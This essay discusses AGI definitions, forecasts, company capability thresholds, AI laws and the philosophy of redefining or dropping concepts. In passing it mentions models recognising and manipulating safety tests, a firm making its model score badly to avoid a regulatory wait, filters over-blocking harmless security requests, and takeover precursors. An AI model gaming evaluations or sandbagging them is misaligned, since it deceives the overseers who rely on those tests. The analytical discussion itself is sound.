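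In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed their forecasts after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

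Cotra no longer relies on a single milestone either. In January 2026 she estimated a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated that year, and a 5% chance that AI would dominate top human experts. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

### "Powerful AI" and "artificial capable intelligence"

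Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The model can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work by itself for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

This definition lists abilities and resources but no effects on society. Amodei considers the effects separately and expects many things to limit them. For example, animal experiments take months however clever the experimenter is, and clinical trials have legal requirements. He can ask how much these limits matter only because his definition leaves out impact. If "powerful AI" meant AI that transforms medicine, the prediction that powerful AI will transform medicine would be true by definition.

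In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats the definition to specify the level of AI that worries him. It amounts to a demanding definition of AGI under a new name, and it has some of the same problems. A system could prove unsolved theorems, as OpenAI's models now have, without being able to write extremely good novels, and Amodei doesn't say how many fields count as "most".

Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, seems to come closer to a definition by impact. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run marketing campaigns, while people only approved some steps and signed the documents. Suleyman calls systems that could do this *artificial capable intelligence*,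 and places them between the AI of 2023 and AGI.

Suleyman says his test, running a profitable online shop, is meant to show whether a machine can have a "meaningful impact in the world". One such shop would barely affect the world economy, so he is using a small effect as evidence of an ability that he expects to have large effects once it is widespread.

A real market is harder to game than most benchmarks, but it is a noisy test. If a thousand agents made reckless bets, one might succeed by luck. And if thousands of equally good agents sold similar products, competition could stop any of them from making $1 million.

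In 2023 Suleyman thought such a system might be only two years away. In January 2026 he was still calling it the next big milestone on the way to AGI (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). That month Cotra gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do.

### Two test cases

A definition based on impact could include an AI that drives nearly every truck in the world but can do nothing else. It could also exclude an AI capable of nearly all human work if a law forbids anyone to use it.

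| Definition | The truck driver | The forbidden system |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's first definition | No | No, as long as the law works |
| Karnofsky's detailed definition | No | Yes, because it could do most jobs |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels | Narrowly transformative, if nobody could reverse the change | Probably radically transformative, because only potential counts |
| Powerful AI | No | Yes, if it is clever and fast enough |
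| Artificial capable intelligence | No | Probably, but it couldn't legally take the test |

The truck driver example shows that fewer narrow systems meet Karnofsky's definitions than it might seem. A narrow system counts only if its one ability changes nearly everything else, as a machine that only invented cheap sources of energy might. AlphaFold changed the study of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, but its impact is far smaller than that of an industrial revolution. People who worry about AI in a particular industry therefore need to use the narrow level, or simply name the industry.

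The forbidden system is a more serious problem for definitions by impact. Laws can keep a working technology from having much effect, and Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples. An economist explaining growth could reasonably say that the forbidden system hasn't transformed anything. But a security official would want to know that it exists, because a thief could copy it and a new government could repeal the law. Karnofsky's first definition also has the perverse result that if a precaution worked perfectly, there would have been no transformative AI to take precautions against.

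### Knowing too late

The main objection to these definitions, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise against AGI, is that people can observe impact only after it has happened. The objection is strongest against terms that explicitly refer to effects, because a company can't delay a release until it knows whether the release transformed society. Karnofsky's first item depends on what people "ultimately" credit for the transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's criterion is even less useful as a warning, because by the time anyone can confirm that a change is irreversible, it is too late to prevent it.

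Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly avoid the objection by defining their levels in terms of *potential* impact, since nobody can be certain of the actual impact in advance. But to judge a system's potential, people have to look at what it can do and guess what would follow, and the guess can be badly wrong. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify AI surveillance as narrowly transformative, but concede that it could have much wider effects if it led to lasting authoritarian rule.

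Forecasters can also look for early signs of impact. Lifland and colleagues predict larger changes from AI revenue and how much AI helps with coding, both of which already measure AI's effects. This helps only if small effects come before large ones, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that radical change might come without any milder transformation first.

A better reply is that planners often need to know what they are worried about more than they need a way to detect it. No one can predict the date of the next great earthquake, but a city can still decide how strong an earthquake its buildings should survive. In 2016, Karnofsky had to decide whether work on AI risk deserved funding. For that he needed a description of the possible change and a rough probability, but not a way to recognise when it began.

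Cotra's latest milestone works in much the same way. She defines *self-sufficient AI* as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations and robots it depends on, that could keep growing if every human suddenly died. This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, since people might still be running the power stations even if AI could. She regards this as an advantage because it exposes real disagreements about the future. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* contains one such disagreement, between Cotra, who thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks it might never happen.

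Nobody could test for self-sufficiency directly, and Cotra expects a period in which people aren't sure whether AI has reached it. But she doesn't want anyone to wait for it before taking precautions. She uses the concept to work out what an AI trying to take over would have to do first, so that people can watch for those steps.

This reply is convincing for a foundation choosing what to fund, or a government deciding how many AI experts to train. It is less helpful to a company that must decide this week whether to release a model. Transformative AI also covers outcomes as different as mass surveillance, the automation of most jobs and a sudden acceleration of science, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the others. To act in time, the company would have to pick a specific danger, work out which abilities would make it possible, and test the model for those.

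## Capability thresholds in place of AGI

Leading AI companies already work in roughly this way. Their safety policies set *capability thresholds*, each of which specifies the level of one dangerous ability that triggers a planned response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds such thresholds in most of them. Eight of the policies also set conditions for halting development plans.

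A company that uses a capability threshold only has to find out whether a model can do one particular thing, which can still be hard. It doesn't have to define intelligence or decide how to combine a model's uneven abilities into one overall measure.

### From a harm to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons works roughly like this:

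1. *Name a harm.* Someone uses a chemical or biological weapon and causes catastrophic damage.
2. *State the ability that would enable it.* The model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon.
3. *Test for the ability.* Anthropic doesn't fix the tests in advance. It gave up prespecified tests in 2024, partly because its most accurate ones kept changing.
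4. *Apply the safeguards.* These include filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security controls.

A higher threshold covers *novel* weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds.

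Both thresholds have borderline cases, since people can disagree about what counts as significant help. But they are much less ambiguous than "AGI", because everyone who applies them is looking for the same kind of ability.

### Three companies compared

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also uses two levels. "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm worse, while "Critical" capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels". In April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels in some areas, apparently for capabilities below the critical levels.

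| Company | Version | One of its thresholds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Models "able to fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself, and stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | A model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant (High) | Security controls |
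| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | A model that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings (added in September 2025) | Safety and security measures, starting before a model reaches the level |

The companies disagree about which dangers need thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation in the same year that OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to other policies. OpenAI has thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic's policy does not.

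They also differ in how firmly they have tied a response to each level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. But the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified the Critical safeguards. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

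### What happened with biology

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower weapons threshold, according to the model's system card, the safety document released with it. Anthropic also treated a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as having reached the lower threshold, and concluded "with some uncertainty" that it fell short of the higher one (*System Card*, 2026). In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold either.

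These judgements affect who can use which capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos. Calling the model AGI would not have helped Anthropic decide which questions to block, or for whom.

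It is difficult to know whether a model helps people make weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests. In the study, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the process of building a virus. About four people in the group with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with about five in the other group (6.6%).

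The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

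The trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement about Opus 5.5, which was released more than a year after the trial began. But it does show that careful testing can take too long to inform a release decision. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, after developers had replaced the tested models. A company that has to decide about a release within weeks must rely on quicker and less realistic tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

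### The terms that laws use

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the company frameworks a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU and Californian laws both refer to generality, but neither depends on the concept of AGI.

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It imposes extra duties on developers of such models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

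SB 53 (2025) applies to *frontier models*, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A foundation model must, among other things, be "designed for generality of output". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains the thresholds they have chosen for catastrophic risk. The law itself defines the catastrophes, which include an AI helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control in a way that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

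The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee can do this without anyone deciding that AGI has arrived, so the vagueness of the term does little harm.

Developers can estimate how much computing a model will need before they start training it, which makes computing a convenient legal test. But it is only a rough guide to danger. If training became ten times as efficient, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to build a model that once took 10²⁶, and the model would fall outside the Californian law. A narrow model trained only on biological data might also be more dangerous than a chatbot, despite using much less computing and having no generality.

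### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines federal legislation based on five principles, none of which refers to AGI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI.

The proposals have different triggers. Commercial release would trigger the mandatory risk assessments that Amodei says Anthropic has long supported. The speed limit would apply to how a company uses a model internally. A developer with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could also block training that it considered too risky.

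Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a delay in training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

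### Dangers that aren't on the list

A list of thresholds can cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to undo. The framework sets no threshold for a harm that builds up slowly or that nobody knows how to measure.

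Companies can still respond to dangers that aren't on their lists. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, but it blocks many hacking requests to Fable and gives only vetted users access to Mythos. It did this because its staff noticed the danger and its executives chose to act. Another company, or Anthropic in a harder year, might not make the same choice without a policy requiring it.

Unforeseen dangers are the best reason to keep a general threshold. The more a system can do, the more likely some of its abilities are harmful in ways that nobody listed. But the sensible response to a jump in general ability is to look for new dangers, since nobody can design safeguards against a danger they haven't identified. Anthropic's policy already requires something like this: the company must publish a new analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has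 already analysed.

### When tests are inconclusive

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking ability. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, which did not establish that Astra had crossed the threshold.

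An inconclusive test is less of a problem if the company has decided in advance what to do when it is unsure. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost *c*, and that going without necessary ones costs *L*. If the safeguards work, they are worth applying whenever the probability *p* that the model is dangerous satisfies

*p* > *c* / *L*

If *L* is 100 times as large as *c*, the company should act at any probability above 1%. The company would then be right to apply safeguards to many models that turn out to be harmless.

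This caution has drawbacks. Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests about computer security. As models improve, companies may be able to rule out fewer dangerous abilities. If every new model counted as having possibly crossed every threshold, the thresholds would no longer distinguish between models. Models may also learn to recognise tests and manipulate the results, as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy.

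### Crossing a threshold without noticing

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to notice when a threshold has been crossed. A model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost would meet it, but so would automation that doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make it three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means achieving that in one year.

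Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only keeping progress steady as other sources of progress ran out, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. It said the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR reviewed the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR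 and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Anthropic's share filings changed quickly that autumn. Zinner reports that on October 26 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model.

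Some of the delay is unavoidable, because benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it. A company can act sooner if it counts expected progress, but then outsiders have to trust its forecasts. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect therefore applies to this threshold too. But the argument over 1.97 was more productive than the one over whether Astra is AGI, because both sides knew what they were trying to measure and better data could have settled most of the disagreement.

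### Who can change the threshold

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 version dropped that general commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations.

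Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Otherwise, crossing the threshold mainly triggers monitoring, security research and outside review. For example, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

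A company that writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and can amend the policy has much the same freedom that Microsoft and OpenAI had with their AGI clause. Some of Anthropic's amendments probably corrected real mistakes, but outsiders can't always tell a correction from a retreat. Legislation like the kind Amodei proposes could help by giving the government some of the power to decide. A better definition wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't have helped with the AGI clause.

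### How much generality comes back

The threshold for automated research looks a lot like a definition of AGI restricted to one occupation. Anthropic counts a cost as competitive if it is within a factor of five of the human cost, the same limit the Forecasting Research Institute uses for AGI. The full threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, though Anthropic tests only AI research for now. A system that could automate research in all these fields would need much of the breadth people associate with AGI.

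Anthropic also relies on a notion of generality when it measures progress. To tell whether progress has doubled, it needs a measure of "aggregate capabilities", for which it uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If abilities stopped rising together, the result would depend on how the index weighted them.

The EU and California use generality to select the models that need attention, and regulators can then look for specific dangers in those models. They need a much weaker notion of generality than an AGI threshold would, because a model can be general enough to deserve inspection without matching people at most tasks. Critics who want to remove AGI from laws and safety policies can therefore accept these laws without contradiction, unless they also think generality is meaningless.

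Amodei's speed limit applies to a "much stronger" model, so lawmakers would have to decide which tests count and how large an improvement triggers the 60-to-90-day wait. A general index could trigger the wait for a model that was no better at AI research. Tests of AI research would fit the rule's purpose better, but a company might avoid the wait by making its model score badly on them.

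## Keeping, splitting, redefining or dropping the concept

Capability thresholds can replace AGI as a trigger for decisions. But people also use the concept to describe systems, predict their behavior and set research goals, so they still have to decide what to do with it. Philosophers call this *conceptual engineering*, which means judging how well a concept serves its purpose and then improving, splitting, replacing or dropping it.

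### How to judge a concept

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how scientists replace a loose everyday concept with a better one, a process he called *explication*. His example was "fish", which once covered nearly anything that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called "piscis", for cold-blooded water animals with a backbone and lifelong gills. He gave four criteria for a good replacement:

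- *Similarity.* It is close enough to the old concept to take its place in most cases.
- *Exactness.* It has clear rules of use.
- *Fruitfulness.* It supports more general statements. Zoologists can say much more about all piscis than about everything that lives in water.
- *Simplicity.* This matters least. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, it only decides between candidates that already meet the other criteria.

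A profit of $100 billion would be an exact test for AGI, but it has almost no similarity to the idea of general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition does well on both similarity and exactness but less well on fruitfulness, because learning that a system meets it tells people little beyond what the definition already requires.

Carnap suspected that some psychological concepts had no adequate numerical replacement, and that scientists might do better with a comparative one, just as "warmer" is useful even without a thermometer. The evidence on AI fits this view, since benchmarks are more useful for ranking models than for determining where AGI begins.

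Before applying Carnap's criteria, we can ask what we want the concept for, a question the philosopher Sally Haslanger raised in her work on gender and race. She judged definitions of these concepts partly by whether they would help people fight oppression. Forecasters, laboratories and contract lawyers want a concept of AGI for different purposes, so they may need different concepts. In a 2025 thesis, Kazankov suggests that a concept's function lies in the effects that lead people to keep using it, often without their saying so. By that standard, one function of "AGI" might be to attract recruits and investors.

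Edouard Machery proposed a stricter test for scientific concepts in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). Psychologists use the word "concept" for several kinds of mental representation, including lists of typical features, remembered examples and small theories. Machery argued that psychologists should drop the term and study each kind separately, because the kinds have too little in common for researchers to discover much that is true of all of them. AGI would pass a test like this if researchers could learn a lot about one AGI by studying another. Nobody can check yet, because people don't agree on any example of AGI. But METR found that models are years further ahead in some kinds of task than in others, which is a reason to expect systems that meet different definitions of AGI to have less in common than the shared name suggests.

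### Phlogiston, planets and jade

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. But metals get heavier when they burn, and Antoine Lavoisier showed that this is because they combine with oxygen. Chemists dropped phlogiston because they had a better explanation of the same facts.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, urged scientists in a 2026 talk to help "delegitimise" general intelligence in the same way. In an earlier post, quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, Vallor argued that a richer scientific account can explain whatever the concept once explained. Scientists now break intelligence down into separate capabilities.

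The comparison with phlogiston is a good objection to the idea that a single hidden faculty produces all intelligent behaviour. It is a weaker objection to AGI, because most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, not what is inside it. If a machine could do most office work, no later discovery about its inner workings would change that. A 4gravitons post compares AGI to a word processor. Word processing isn't a single scientific ability, and word processors never did everything a secretary did in the 1960s, but people know what the term means, and the machines transformed office work. This defence covers only economic definitions, and it assumes that many intellectual tasks come "bundled together", which the post doesn't try to show.

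Vallor would stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask instead which capabilities people and the planet need. That is a better question for someone choosing what to build, but a government also has to prepare for capabilities that companies build even though nobody needs them.

Astronomers redefined "planet" after finding Eris, a body about as large as Pluto. They expected to find more like it, so a definition that included Pluto might have had to include dozens of others. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Some planetary scientists still ignore the definition, but schoolbooks changed. The vote had this effect because astronomers already had an organization with the authority to settle names, which AI researchers lack.

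Specialists can split a concept even if everyone else keeps it, as mineralogists did with "jade". In 1863 Alexis Damour showed that stones sold under that name were two chemically different materials, now called nephrite and jadeite. Mineralogists use the separate names because the chemistry of one is a poor guide to the chemistry of the other. Jewellers still sell both as jade because their customers care more about how a stone looks.

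### A scorecard for definitions

DAF-AGI, the framework that Aguilera Briones published in June 2026, applies conceptual engineering directly to AGI. He assumes that the concept's job is to settle in public whether a system counts, and rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. *Test.* Could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
2. *Breadth.* Does it require a range of abilities fixed in advance, or success on unfamiliar tasks?
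3. *Autonomy.* Is it explicit about whether the system has to set its own goals?
4. *Comparison.* Is it clear who or what the system has to match?
5. *Stability.* Does it keep the same meaning over time, with a record of any changes?

| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
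| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He keeps the ratings separate because a total would hide the differences between definitions. He also audits each definition, asking who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can revise the rules. OpenAI's charter does badly because it appoints nobody to certify AGI and OpenAI can change it internally. The ARC puzzles based on Chollet's definition do better because they have public prizes and numbered versions, although their authors still control the tasks.

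Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under the definition in the table's top row. The framework also shows why the claim sounds stronger than it is. *A Definition of AGI* also compares AI with a well-educated adult, but it requires a system to match that adult across all ten abilities, while the claim counts only the tasks on which AI does better.

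He did all the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether other people would give the same ratings. He also composed both the claim and the top-row definition from arguments he considers common. That definition got the worst ratings and was the only one under which the claim passed, but no particular person had proposed it. The choice of examples matters elsewhere too. OpenAI's charter lost marks for not specifying a percentile or a cost limit, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which specifies both, would presumably have scored higher.

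A more basic limit is how he interprets fruitfulness. For Carnap, a fruitful concept supports many general statements, but Aguilera Briones counts a definition as fruitful if it gives comparable verdicts over time and someone is accountable for revising it. A definition could therefore do well on every criterion and still be useless for predicting what a system will do next. He accepts that forecasters, or people deciding when to take precautions, should weigh the criteria differently. His scorecard is much more useful for writing a contract or a law than for judging whether AGI is a good scientific concept.

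### When an argument about a word is about something else

People who argue about whether a system is AGI often know that they define the term differently, and carry on anyway. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain why this can be reasonable. They imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have tasted the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't. The cooks may agree completely about how it tastes but disagree about how hot food should be before they call it "spicy". Their argument would then be a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which people press for the usage of a word they prefer by using it that way, often without realising it. The argument is worth having if it decides, say, whether the cooks warn their guests.

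If Microsoft and OpenAI had argued in late 2025 about whether a model was AGI, they could have agreed on every test score and still had a real dispute about whether such a model should end Microsoft's exclusive rights. Disputes like this can also arise when no money is at stake. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values. OpenAI's charter, for example, counts only economically valuable work. Someone who rejects that definition because it seems to leave out caring for a sick parent is objecting to a judgement about what matters.

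But arguing about the word may be a poor way to settle the real dispute. *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (Marques) argues that negotiating over what a word should mean is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people could agree on what "AGI" means and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. *The Concept of Democracy* (Cappelen, 2023) adds that people negotiating over a word usually have to explain what they care about without using it, and may then find that they no longer need the word.

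Negotiation also works best between people who have to reach an agreement. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, had to agree because they had a contract to amend. Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus had no such need when they disagreed in public about whether AGI had arrived, and they did not settle on a meaning.

### Keep it

The best argument for keeping the concept of AGI is that people can learn something from the term even when it is loosely defined. If a newspaper reports that "this company expects AGI by 2028", readers can infer that the company expects its systems to become much more capable at many things soon, and that it will probably hire and raise money on that basis. Anyone who needs to know more can ask what the company means. A shared loose term also helps people with different definitions find and read each other's work.

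If a company predicts AGI by 2028 without defining it, newspaper readers can't ask what it means, so each may imagine something different. The company can also hardly be wrong, because in 2028 it can choose whichever definition its latest model meets.

People could reduce this problem by using the concept mainly for comparisons. "This company expects a much more general system by 2028" is a duller headline, but it doesn't imply that anything special happens at a particular point.

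### Split it

Timothy Nguyen argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that debates would be more precise if each facet of intelligence had its own term. He points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models intelligent, while LeCun considers them less smart than a cat. Nguyen thinks Hinton is referring to how the models behave and LeCun to how well they reason and plan, so each may be right about the facet he has in mind.

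If people split AGI into separate milestones, the company would have to make several predictions. It might predict that by 2028 AI will do most office tasks, but won't match an adult on all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* or learn a new job as quickly as a person. Readers could then see which prediction affected them, and the company could be right about one and wrong about another. This is the best argument for splitting, and it gets stronger the further apart the milestones turn out to be.

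If AI reached all the milestones within a few months of each other, the extra terms would add complexity for little benefit. New terms also have trouble catching on outside the field that needs them. The philosopher Kevin Scharp has proposed replacing "truth" with two concepts, "ascending truth" and "descending truth", but people don't use either term in conversation. Some splits can also mislead people. When the DeepMind researchers classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", a reader who missed the word "emerging" would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was already AGI.

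### Redefine it

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the company is predicting that by the end of 2028 someone will be selling a system that meets fixed standards of breadth, skill and cost. This definition makes the prediction testable, because forecasters can put a probability on it and check whether it was right when the date comes.

P. F. Strawson, a British philosopher, objected to Carnap that replacing a concept with a more exact one may change the subject. It can be hard to tell when this has happened. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) give an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates discusses the view that justice means treating friends well and enemies badly. That could be a bizarre view about justice or a theory of something else.

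One way to check whether a new definition has changed the subject is to look at the questions people were asking. Cappelen points out that doctors stopped talking about the four humours, the bodily fluids that once explained illness, but kept asking why people get sick. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is very useful to someone who wants to know when machines will be able to do their office job. It is almost no use to someone who wants to know whether machines will have minds, and that person can fairly complain that the subject has changed.

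The more practical problem is that the public won't have read the definition. *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* describes a scientist who defines sentience so that a robot can qualify by recognising itself in a mirror. When the news reports that a robot is sentient, most people will assume it is sentient in the ordinary sense. A company that met a modest definition of AGI could mislead people in the same way without saying anything false.

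AGI has also been redefined repeatedly, in incompatible ways and without success, which Cappelen considers a reason to give up on a word. A trusted standards body might settle on one definition, as the International Astronomical Union did for "planet". But Aguilera Briones suspects that everyone able to define AGI has a stake in the result. He therefore cares less about finding a neutral author than about letting others contest and revise the definition, especially governments without a leading AI company in their country. The 19 countries in a Latin American index he cites produce about 6.6% of world output but receive only 1.12% of AI investment. He argues that such countries could still afford the expertise to question a definition written elsewhere, because expertise costs far less than computing power.

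### Drop it

Cappelen's book makes the case for abandoning the word "democracy", and sets out four reasons for giving up any word:

- *Mismatch.* The word doesn't refer to what its users, on reflection, want to talk about.
- *Verbal disputes.* People keep arguing at cross purposes because of it.
- *Bad effects.* Using it does harm.
- *Better alternatives.* Other words do the job better.

Two arguments against the concept of AGI are strong. The term leads to verbal disputes, such as LeCun's with Hassabis, and there are alternatives to it, at least for forecasts and safety rules, where people can name the ability they mean. A third argument, that the term doesn't cover what people want to talk about, depends on the definition. Cappelen's check is to tell people what a word covers and ask whether that is what they want to talk about. Many people would say no if told that "AGI" covers the chatbots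 of 2023, but that counts only against definitions that include them. The evidence that the term has bad effects is the weakest part of the case, because it is hard to separate the effects of the word from those of the money and rivalry around it.

Dropping the word "AGI" could push the company to say what it expects to happen by 2028, but it doesn't force anyone to be clear. OpenAI left its substitute goal, an autonomous AI researcher, undefined too. Without the word, a company that expects its systems to become good at nearly everything would also have to list abilities, and the list would leave some out.

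People who agree that a word is defective may still find it hard to avoid. Cappelen is sympathetic to Machery's case against "concept", but he uses the word throughout his book, and in its title, because avoiding it would make the book less accessible.

People and institutions can stop using "AGI" even if the public doesn't. Cappelen concedes that getting everyone to abandon a word is very difficult, but points out that anyone can stop using it today, whereas changing its meaning takes the cooperation of millions of people. He advises people who hope to redefine a harmful word to avoid it in the meantime. When Oscar Wilde was asked in court whether a story was blasphemous, he replied that "blasphemous" was "not a word of mine". Psychologists phased out "mental retardation", and anthropologists have nearly stopped using "primitive". Lawmakers, journals and forecasters could likewise avoid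 "AGI" in their own work. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already don't use the term.

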